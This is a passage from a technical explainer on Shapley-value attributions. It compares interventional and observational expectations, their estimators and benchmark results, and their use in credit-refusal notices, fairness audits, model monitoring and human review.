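Using fewer background rows saves time but adds noise. For tabular data, SHAP uses at most 100 rows by default and draws a random subsample from larger background datasets. Take the earlier linear model x₁ + 2x₂ with standardised features, whose interventional attributions for the input (1, 1) are 1 and 2. With 100 random rows, the standard errors of these attributions are 0.1 and 0.2, or 10% of each. With 1,000 rows, they fall to about 3%.

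Choosing a different population for the background has a much larger effect. For the applicant with a high income and low debt, who scores 700, four possible backgrounds give these attributions:

| Background data | Average score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten applicants | 592 | 64 | 44 |
| The five with a low income | 508 | 128 | 64 |
| The five with a high income | 676 | 0 | 24 |
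| The five with high debt | 516 | 96 | 88 |

Each of these answers correctly explains why the applicant scored higher than a particular group, and her income cannot distinguish her from other people with a high income. But an attribution of 64 points to income means little unless the reader knows which group she is being compared with, so anyone who reports interventional attributions should also describe the background data.

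### Exact matching

The observational expectation requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which differs for every coalition. A model with three features needs six such distributions, and one with 14 features needs 16,382.

The most direct method, used for the ten applicants, keeps only the rows that match the known values. Sundararajan and Najmi turn it into an algorithm. For each order of the features, the algorithm starts with all the rows. As each feature joins the coalition, it deletes the rows that disagree with the explained input on that feature and credits the feature with the change in the average output. This method runs f only on real rows, and its estimates approach the true values as the number of matching rows grows.

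Continuous features cause a problem because two applicants rarely share the same value. Suppose the lender records incomes and debts to the cent, and no two applicants match on either. Conditioning on any one feature then leaves only the applicant's own row. Whichever feature comes first in the ordering gets the whole difference between her score and the average, and the later ones get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all receive equal credit. For the applicant who scores 700, income and debt would get 54 points each. If the explanation also included her unique customer number, which the model does not use, each of the three would get 36.

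Sundararajan and Najmi saw this happen with a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical attributions. They then relaxed the matching rule to accept rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the explained input on each known feature. These two settings gave different attributions, even for a blood measurement that the model ignored, and they found no clear way to choose between the settings.

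This result counts against exact matching more than against the observational expectation itself. In the population the applicants come from, the distribution of debt is almost the same at an income of $52,310.17 as at $52,310.18. An analyst cannot learn this from a sample in which every income is unique without assuming that similar incomes go with similar debts. Every practical estimator relies on some assumption of this kind.

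### Modelling the missing features

Aas and colleagues proposed kernel weighting, which keeps all the rows but gives more weight to those that resemble the explained input on the known features. A bandwidth setting determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The method then replaces each row's values for the known features with the input's values and takes the weighted average of the outputs of f.

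The bandwidth moves the estimate between the two expectations. Suppose we know only that an applicant has a high income, and we give each high-income row a weight of 1 and each low-income row a weight of w. The estimated value is

$$\hat v(\{\text{income}\})=\frac{3380+3020\,w}{5+5w}.$$

With w = 0 this is the observational value, 676, with w = 1 it is the interventional value, 640, and with w = 1/2 it is 652. When many features are known, few rows are similar on all of them, so the analyst must either use only those few rows or include dissimilar ones.

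Another approach assumes a shape for the data. If the features are jointly normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the missing features have the conditional mean

$$\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}+\Sigma_{\mathrm{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),$$

and a similar formula gives their conditional covariance. The analyst estimates μ and Σ once, draws replacements for each coalition, and averages f over them. For a linear f the conditional mean is enough. Chen and colleagues showed in their 2020 paper that the exponential part of the calculation then does not depend on the explained input, so one slow computation serves every prediction. When they instead sampled the coalitions, stronger correlation made the estimates converge more slowly.

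A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption of normality. It converts each feature to a normal scale using its ranks, draws the missing features on that scale, and converts them back. Each feature can have any distribution, but the dependence between features is still assumed to be Gaussian, which rules out a strong tendency for extreme values to occur together.

Generative methods learn the dependence between features from data. One fits a decision tree for each coalition, with the known features as inputs and the missing ones as outputs, and draws replacements from the training rows in the matching leaf. Another, called VAEAC, trains a single neural network to fill in any set of hidden features, so it covers all coalitions.

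### Predicting the output directly

The observational value is the prediction of f's output from X_S that minimizes expected squared error, so an analyst can estimate it by training a regression to predict f(X) from X_S. This regression is trained on f's outputs, whereas the 2009 retraining approach used the real outcomes. "Separate" regression fits a new model for every coalition. "Surrogate" regression fits one model to a dataset that repeats every row once per coalition, with the missing features blanked out. If the original data has 1,000 rows, the expanded dataset has 254,000 rows for eight features and more than 65 million for 16.

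One advantage of regression is that it needs f's outputs only on the real training rows and the explained input. The sampling methods run f on constructed inputs, some of which will be unrealistic if their model of the data is imperfect. An observational attribution estimated by sampling can then depend on outputs that the observational expectation is supposed to exclude. A disadvantage of regression is that each new f needs new regressions, whereas a model of the features can be reused for any f.

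*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) removes most of the training from separate regression. It uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples and predicts the outputs for new rows without further training. For each coalition S, the analyst gives it the columns in S and f's outputs.

### How the estimators compare

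In simulations, an analyst knows the data distribution and can calculate the true observational attributions. Olsen and colleagues did this with eight jointly normal features, 1,000 training rows and several levels of correlation. Methods that correctly assumed normality were usually the most accurate. The interventional estimate was among the best when the features were independent, as expected because the two expectations are then equal, but it was often the worst at high correlation. On data from a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution, the method that assumed normality did worse, and VAEAC was generally second to the method that assumed the correct distribution.

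For real data nobody knows the true values, so both studies score each method by how well its estimated v(S) predicts f(x), averaged over coalitions and test inputs. Lower is better:

| Method | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census income (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel weighting | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
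| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate regression, best of five types | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN (version 2.5, also trained on real data) | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The true observational value scores best by definition, so the interventional row shows how much the two expectations differ, not the error in computing the interventional one.

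The score can rank the methods, but it doesn't measure how close the best one is to the truth. For the five applicants with a high income, the interventional value had a mean squared error of 3,600 as a guess at their scores, and the true observational value had 2,304. The difference, 1,296, is the square of the 36 points between the two values. In general, a method's error is its score minus the score of the true v. In real data the true v is unknown, so a method that scores 1.136 on the abalone data could be nearly perfect or still have a noticeable error.

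Differences between scores are still meaningful because the unknown part cancels out, and they show that the choice of regression matters. The wine model was a random forest, and so was the best regression for explaining it. The 2026 paper describes TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method where it is not the best itself. That is fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where TabPFN improved on the interventional row by only about a fifth as much as the forests did.

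TabPFN also failed when the analysts gave it the full table once and marked features as missing only at prediction time. The same version then scored 5.074 on the abalone data instead of 1.136. The paper suggests that this happened because the synthetic tables used to train TabPFN rarely contained entirely empty columns.

Computing time varied even more than accuracy. On the census data, the best separate regression took 35 days of processor time and TabPFN took three days on a graphics card, although times on different hardware are not strictly comparable. In one simulation, a regression method trained in under two minutes and then explained 250 predictions in half a second. The Gaussian method took 37 minutes and the interventional one 36, mostly because f itself was slow. Allowing for dependence therefore need not take much longer than ignoring it, but it adds a source of error, which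 is the more serious drawback.

### The errors of a second fitted model

The estimated value of a coalition is the true value plus an error, v̂(S) = v(S) + e(S). Shapley values are linear, so each estimated attribution equals the true attribution plus the Shapley value of e. An estimated observational attribution therefore depends on both f and the errors of the model that supplied the conditional values.

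Suppose again that x₁ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, that x₂ is its square, and that f = x₁ + x₂. The correlation is zero, so a Gaussian estimator treats the features as independent. For the input (1, 1) it gives:

| | v({x₁}) | v({x₂}) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True observational values | 2 | 1 | 7/6 | 1/6 |
| Gaussian estimate | 5/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The estimate doubles the credit of x₂ and equals the interventional answer. Both pairs add up to 4/3, so checking the sum does not reveal the error. More data would not help either, because the true correlation is zero.

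Interventional estimates also have errors because they use a limited number of background rows and sampled coalitions, but these errors shrink as the analyst uses more of each. If the estimates include every coalition, they give unused features an attribution of exactly zero, however small the background. A nonzero observational attribution for an unused feature could reflect real information about the output or a badly fitted second model, and the analyst can't tell which from the number alone.

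The second model is harder to fit with limited data, and estimating the dependence between features badly can add more error than ignoring it. When Olsen and colleagues cut the training data from 1,000 rows to 100, the interventional estimate became relatively more accurate as an approximation to the observational values.

### Confidence intervals

Most of these methods return a number without indicating its uncertainty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals for its dataset-wide observational importance, which measures reductions in squared error.

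The method fits a copula on two-thirds of the data, uses it to estimate each feature's contribution for every row in the remaining third, and repeats this until each third has been held out once. The average contribution is the estimate, and the spread across rows gives the standard error. When v(S) is estimated from a few random draws, the noise in those draws inflates the squared error (f − v(S))² and must be corrected for. Gnasso splits the draws in half, computes f − v(S) from each half, and multiplies the two differences, so that the noise cancels on average.

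A 95% interval should contain the true importance in 95% of repeated samples. With 500 rows and five independent normal features, the actual coverage was between 0.91 and 0.96. But when the features are independent, the two expectations are equal, so this test omits the main difficulty. Coverage for a pair of dependent features was lower:

| Dependence between the two features | Coverage, first feature | Coverage, second feature |
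|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Correlation 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Correlation 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Non-normal dependence, Gaussian copula fitted | 0.80 | 0.88 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is too small, and Gnasso reports that more data do not fix the coverage. In the last row, the copula has the wrong form, so the intervals are centred on the wrong value. In the earlier example with f = 2x₁ + x₃ and an unused x₂, observational intervals had coverage of 0.77 and 0.70 for the two correlated features. Interventional intervals built the same way from the same data had coverage of 0.90 for both.

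The intervals are therefore reliable when the features are only weakly dependent, which is also when the choice of expectation matters least. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group of correlated features, or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

### What the software computes by default

Gnasso writes that recent releases of SHAP default to the interventional expectation for trees, but they do so only if the user supplies background data. According to the SHAP documentation, the default attributions for a two-class XGBoost model add up to log-odds rather than a probability. TreeSHAP can explain probabilities only in its interventional version.

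The R package shapr is intended for observational values, but the user must choose the estimator. *Package 'shapr'* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, October 2026), the manual for version 1.1.0, lists eleven options for the required argument "approach". One of them, "independence", gives the interventional expectation, so a user can obtain either quantity from the same function.

After that choice, shapr's defaults also affect the result. Kernel weighting uses a fixed bandwidth of 0.1 unless the user asks the package to optimise it. The regression options fit a linear regression, which was among the least accurate methods in Olsen and colleagues' simulations when f contained interactions. The user must also supply the value of the empty coalition, for which Jullum and colleagues suggest the average outcome in the training data. If the model's predictions are too high on average, the attributions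 then also include that excess. A published observational attribution is reproducible only if it is reported with the estimator, its settings and the value of the empty coalition.

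## Matching the expectation to the purpose

Each expectation has a serious fault, and avoiding one means accepting the other. Kumar and colleagues called this a "catch-22" in 2020. The observational expectation requires a separate model of how the features depend on each other, and its attributions depend on which features the explanation includes. The interventional expectation avoids both problems, but it runs f on inputs unlike any in the data. In their example, a model has three features, and x₃ is always the product of x₁ and x₂. For the input (2, 3, 6), the coalition of x₁ and x₂ keeps the 2 and 3 but replaces the 6 with other values, and any value except 6 breaks the rule. Kumar and colleagues concluded that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance.

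Chen and colleagues replied in the same year that neither fault is disqualifying, because people can use the interventional expectation for attributions "true to the model" and the observational one for attributions "true to the data". They think most applications call for attributions true to the model. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the interventional expectation dominates recent research, and the most widely used SHAP packages compute it.

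### Yardsticks that presuppose the answer

Chen and colleagues supported their reply with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. They computed both kinds of attribution for each applicant, ranked the applicant's features by each kind, and reset up to ten features, one at a time, to their average values. They considered an explanation better if resetting features in its ranked order lowered the applicant's predicted risk faster. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

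It could hardly have lost. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of default are a linear function of the features. If feature i has the coefficient bᵢ and the mean μᵢ, resetting it lowers the log-odds by

$$f(x)-f(x_1,\dots,\mu_i,\dots,x_n)=b_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

which is exactly its interventional attribution. After k resets, the total fall is the sum of k interventional attributions. Resetting the features with the largest ones first therefore gives the largest possible fall at every step, and no other ranking can beat it. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation for their result.

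The observational ranking does worse for the earlier model f = x₂. With a correlation of 0.8 and the input (2, 0.5), the observational attributions are 0.8 for x₁ and −0.3 for x₂. Someone who follows this ranking resets x₁ first, and the output stays at 0.5.

In their simulations with linear models of three or ten features, Janzing and colleagues also used bᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the "correct" attribution. The interventional errors could therefore come only from sampling, while the observational errors included the whole difference between the two definitions.

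Janzing and colleagues justify their standard by noting that these terms add up to the difference between the output and its average. Observational attributions add up to the same difference, so the sum does not show that each term belongs to its own feature, which is the point in dispute.

A standard for judging explanations can still be right if it follows from the explanation's purpose. If an applicant really could reset one input at a time to its average, she would need to know bᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). But her purpose would then settle the choice, and the experiment would add no further evidence for it.

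### Scientific discovery

The second experiment by Chen and colleagues has a correct answer that doesn't depend on either definition. They took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They then picked 40 of the genes at random and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. The correct answer was therefore the list of those 40 genes.

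They then trained a Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients, and ranked the genes by their average absolute attribution. At every cutoff, the observational ranking included more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, and both did better than a random order.

A Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, which then get interventional attributions of zero. Those zeros are correct for the Lasso, so the experiment does not show that the interventional expectation misdescribes the model. But a biologist who uses them to study the drug response would miss real causes.

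Observational attributions recover some of the genes that the Lasso dropped. Suppose genes A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and the Lasso uses only A. If both are standardised and jointly normal, B's average absolute attribution is about 72% of A's.

B gets this credit whether it affects the drug response or is only correlated with a gene that does, because the calculation uses only the Lasso and the distribution of the genes. The observational ranking can therefore suggest candidates for laboratory tests, but it does not establish which genes are causes. In this experiment, recovering causal genes improved the ranking more than including non-causal genes correlated with them harmed it, but this could change with other patterns of correlation.

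Chen and colleagues also found a faster way to get a similar result. An Elastic Net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which makes the regression spread its weight over correlated genes. Using interventional attributions, they found more of the 40 genes with an Elastic Net than with a Lasso, and about as many as they found using observational attributions with a Lasso. Preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

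Discovery therefore does not always require the observational expectation. A researcher who is free to choose the model can pick one that spreads credit across correlated features, then explain it with the interventional expectation. Chen and colleagues tested this only for linear models. They also suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two expectations agree, but the attributions would then apply to those factors rather than the original features.

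### Debugging

A developer looking for the cause of a wrong output needs to know which inputs f responds to, because changing any other input would not correct the output. The interventional expectation suits this purpose, whereas an observational attribution can assign importance to an input that f never uses.

A suitable attribution shows where to look for an error, but not how much fixing it would change the score. Suppose that the one applicant among the original ten with high income and high debt really has low debt, and her debt was entered incorrectly. Her score is 580. Relative to the average of 592, the interventional expectation attributes −56 points to her debt and the observational expectation attributes −86. Both point to the faulty entry, but the developer can learn only by running the model again that correcting it raises her score by 120 points, to 700.

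Developers can check an attribution method on a model whose behaviour they know. Sarpong and Commey describe such a test for text classifiers. The tester plants a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the answer, and confirms that the trained model relies on it. A good method should rank the shortcut near the top. The test does not assume either definition, because the correct ranking is established by an experiment on the model.

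Kumar and colleagues mention that a developer may want to know whether an error occurred while a feature was being processed, or whether the model would be more accurate without a feature. Shapley values may prompt the developer to investigate, but they do not answer either question. The developer can answer the second directly by retraining the model without the feature.

Users can also misread SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and co-workers in which many data scientists did not understand what the values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

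### Reasons for refusing credit

US law comes close to specifying which expectation lenders must use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to state its principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of Regulation B, explains that when the lender uses a scoring system, these reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored in the system". This requirement matches the unused-feature rule. A notice based on observational attributions could have violated it in the earlier example by naming the salary band as a reason, even though the model did not use it.

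Leaving unscored features out of the calculation does not solve the problem, because the observational expectation also moves credit between scored features. Let the score be 0.1x₁ + x₂, where both features are standardised and jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant with the values (−2, −0.5) scores −0.7:

| Expectation | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −0.20 | −0.50 |
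| Observational | −0.98 | +0.28 |

The low x₂ counts against her more than twice as much as the low x₁. A notice based on the observational attributions would name only x₁ and treat x₂ as counting in her favour. The official interpretation also forbids a lender to leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

The CFPB does not prescribe a method for selecting reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants "at or slightly above" the minimum passing score, or below the average for all applicants. Many scoring systems add up points for each factor. In such a system, a factor contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which factors are considered, so its interventional attribution is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points in the background data. For these systems,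 both examples therefore rank factors by interventional attributions, with different background data. The CFPB also accepts any method with substantially similar results, which the observational expectation may not produce when factors are correlated.

The choice of comparison group can change the reasons. Suppose the lender approves scores of 560 or more and refuses an applicant with a low income and high debt, who scores 500. Filling in missing features from three different sources gives:

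| Comparison | Score or average | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten applicants | 592 | −56 | −36 |
| The applicant who narrowly passed (high income, high debt) | 580 | −80 | 0 |
| An applicant who passed easily (high income, low debt) | 700 | −120 | −80 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary. A notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and show her where she fell short. Here, comparing her with an applicant who narrowly passed singles out income. A high income would have been enough for approval, while low debt would have raised her score only to 540. But the comparison leaves out the 40 points she loses for high debt, because the other applicant has high debt too. Averaging over many applicants near the boundary makes such an omission less likely.

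Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to a procedure that Nair and co-workers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for generating notices. The procedure first groups related features into factors that a lender can name, such as credit history. It then uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference between the refused applicant and an approved reference, and reports the factors with the largest shares. The reference can be on the approval boundary, but Nair and co-workers illustrate the procedure with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

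A good reference does not settle how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley values are:

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
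|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender's figure for her credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would be ranked as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify how it treats joint effects by the purposes of the notice.

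Switching to the observational expectation would not remove this difficulty, because the Shapley formula divides joint effects in the same way for any v. A lender could reasonably start from interventional attributions with references near the decision boundary, then test corrections one at a time to see whether the notice omits a factor that would have changed the decision. The lender can add some reasons, since the CFPB sets no fixed number and only advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

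These duties remain despite recent changes in US policy. Shanklin and colleagues report that in 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on notices for complex algorithms, and that a 2026 rule removed Regulation B's "effects test" for neutral lending criteria that disadvantage a protected group. The rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

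### Advice on what to change

A person who asks why a lender refused her often wants to know what to do next. She cannot reliably learn this from attributions under either expectation. For the refused applicant who scores 500, the attributions of income and debt are −56 and −36 under the interventional expectation and −50 and −42 under the observational one. A high income would win this applicant approval and low debt would not, but neither pair of attributions shows this.

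An attribution can even lead someone to change a feature in the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues give the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the attribution of x is +2 under either expectation. Knowing that her x is above average and that it helped her, she may try to raise it further, but her output is already at its maximum and any change to x will lower it.

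Their other example is a product of independent features with means of zero, so every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For three features with the values 1, 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each attribution is 10/3. Raising the first feature by 1 doubles the output to 20, while raising the third by 1 increases it only to 11.

These failures occur because a Shapley value averages a feature's effects across many coalitions, and the effect of changing only that feature in the person's actual input is one of many in that average. Kumar and colleagues point instead to methods that search for a similar input with a better output, and to versions that allow changes only to features a person can alter. The LendingClub experiment did not have this restriction, and its features included age, which an applicant cannot change to the average.

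Running the model on a proposed new input gives the model's exact score for that input, but predicting what will happen if someone acts on the advice also requires causal knowledge about the world.

### Audits for proxies and hidden discrimination

The interventional expectation suits an auditor checking whether a model uses a protected field, and the observational expectation suits one looking for proxies for that field.

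Using the interventional expectation is more dangerous if the developer wants to mislead the auditor. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and co-workers, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations look fair.

Suppose the earlier lender, with its two equally common kinds of applicants, scores high income with high debt 200 points below low income with low debt. Income's interventional attribution then falls to zero and debt gets all 100 points, even though no applicant has either combination. If income stood for a protected attribute, the model would appear not to depend on it.

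The observational attributions would stay at 50 each. An auditor who distrusts the developer should therefore estimate them with a method that runs f only on real records, or directly compare f's average output across groups.

Some audits use attributions as data for a further test. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a classifier trained to predict a person's group from the model's feature attributions. If it does better than chance, the features contribute differently for different groups.

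This test can find differences that don't appear in the model's outputs. One group's advantage on one feature may cancel its disadvantage on another, which leaves the groups with equal scores. When the attributions add up to the output minus a constant, the output must be independent of group if the full set of attributions is.

Ferrara compares the two expectations in this test, in joint work that also appears in Mougan Navarro (2025), *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. The comparison covers four prediction tasks based on US census data: income, employment, moving house and travel time to work. It uses the AUC, the probability that the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing would give 0.5. The inspector's AUC was between 0.69 and 0.79, depending on the task, and switching expectations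 changed it by about one part in a million.

The agreement in AUC is little help in choosing between the expectations, because the model and the inspector were both linear. For a linear model, both kinds of attribution are linear transformations of the inputs, and one kind can usually be converted into the other. When it can, a linear inspector can separate the groups equally well with either, however strongly the features are correlated.

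The inspector's coefficients for the income task also agreed to within about 0.00002, apart from one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. This is more surprising, because different attributions would normally lead to different coefficients, and it suggests that the two kinds of attribution were almost identical in these data. Ferrara compares the coefficients for only one pair of groups, and the result gives no reason to expect agreement for non-linear models.

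### Monitoring a deployed model

A lender may not learn for years whether a borrower repays, so it cannot check its model's recent accuracy directly. Mougan Navarro proposes watching for "explanation shift", a difference between the attributions on the training data and those on new data. This comparison requires no repayment outcomes, and it can reveal changes that don't show up in the scores alone, such as a rise in one feature's contribution that offsets a fall in another's.

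The interventional expectation with fixed background data suits this purpose. Each attribution is then a fixed function of the inputs that f uses, so a shift in the attributions means that those inputs have changed. If the background data were updated, the attributions could change even for identical inputs.

Observational attributions also depend on the correlations between features. In the earlier example, with the model f = x₂ and the input (2, 0.5), suppose that the correlation between the features falls from 0.8 to 0. If the analyst estimates the correlation from the new data, the observational attributions change from 0.8 and −0.3 to 0 and 0.5, even though the model, the input and the output are unchanged. If the analyst keeps the old correlation, the attributions describe a relation that no longer exists. The interventional attributions are 0 and 0.5 at both correlations.

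Attributions computed with either expectation cannot show that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. If a recession makes borrowers with the same incomes and debts default more often, the model's outputs and attributions stay the same while its accuracy falls. A lender still has to check its predictions against repayments as they become known.

### Human review of individual cases

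In many organisations, a person sees the model's score and an explanation before making a decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether the choice of expectation affects such decisions. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw a score, a bar chart of attributions and reasons in words, and did not know which of eight Shapley variants had produced the explanation. In some cases they saw no explanation.

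None of the variants reliably improved accuracy. Observational attributions nevertheless made people more confident, raising the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence by 58% compared with no explanation. Interventional attributions raised the odds by 11%, which is too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

The observational attributions raised confidence even though the study's fast approximation computed them less accurately. The approximation's top-ranked feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 63% of the time for observational attributions and 80% of the time for interventional ones. An organisation that judges explanations by how confident its reviewers feel could therefore choose the observational expectation without making better decisions.

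### Questions, expectations and risks

| Question | Suitable expectation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs caused this faulty output? | Interventional | Some of the credit may come from outputs for unrealistic inputs |
| Why did the lender refuse this applicant? | Interventional, with references near the approval boundary | Dividing a joint effect can hide a factor whose correction would have changed the decision |
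| What should she change? | Neither; run the model on the proposed input | Changing one attribute in the world may change others |
| Does the model read a protected field? | Interventional | A developer can hide the dependence by altering outputs for unrealistic inputs |
| Do the outputs reveal a protected attribute through proxies? | Observational | The credit does not show which features act as proxies |
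| Which features deserve study as possible causes of an outcome? | Observational, or interventional for a model that spreads weight over correlated features | Features that are merely correlated with causes also get credit |
| Have the inputs that a deployed model uses changed? | Interventional, with fixed background data | The model can become less accurate without any change in the attributions |
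| Will the explanation help a reviewer decide? | Neither improved accuracy in the fraud study | Reviewers may become more confident without becoming more accurate |
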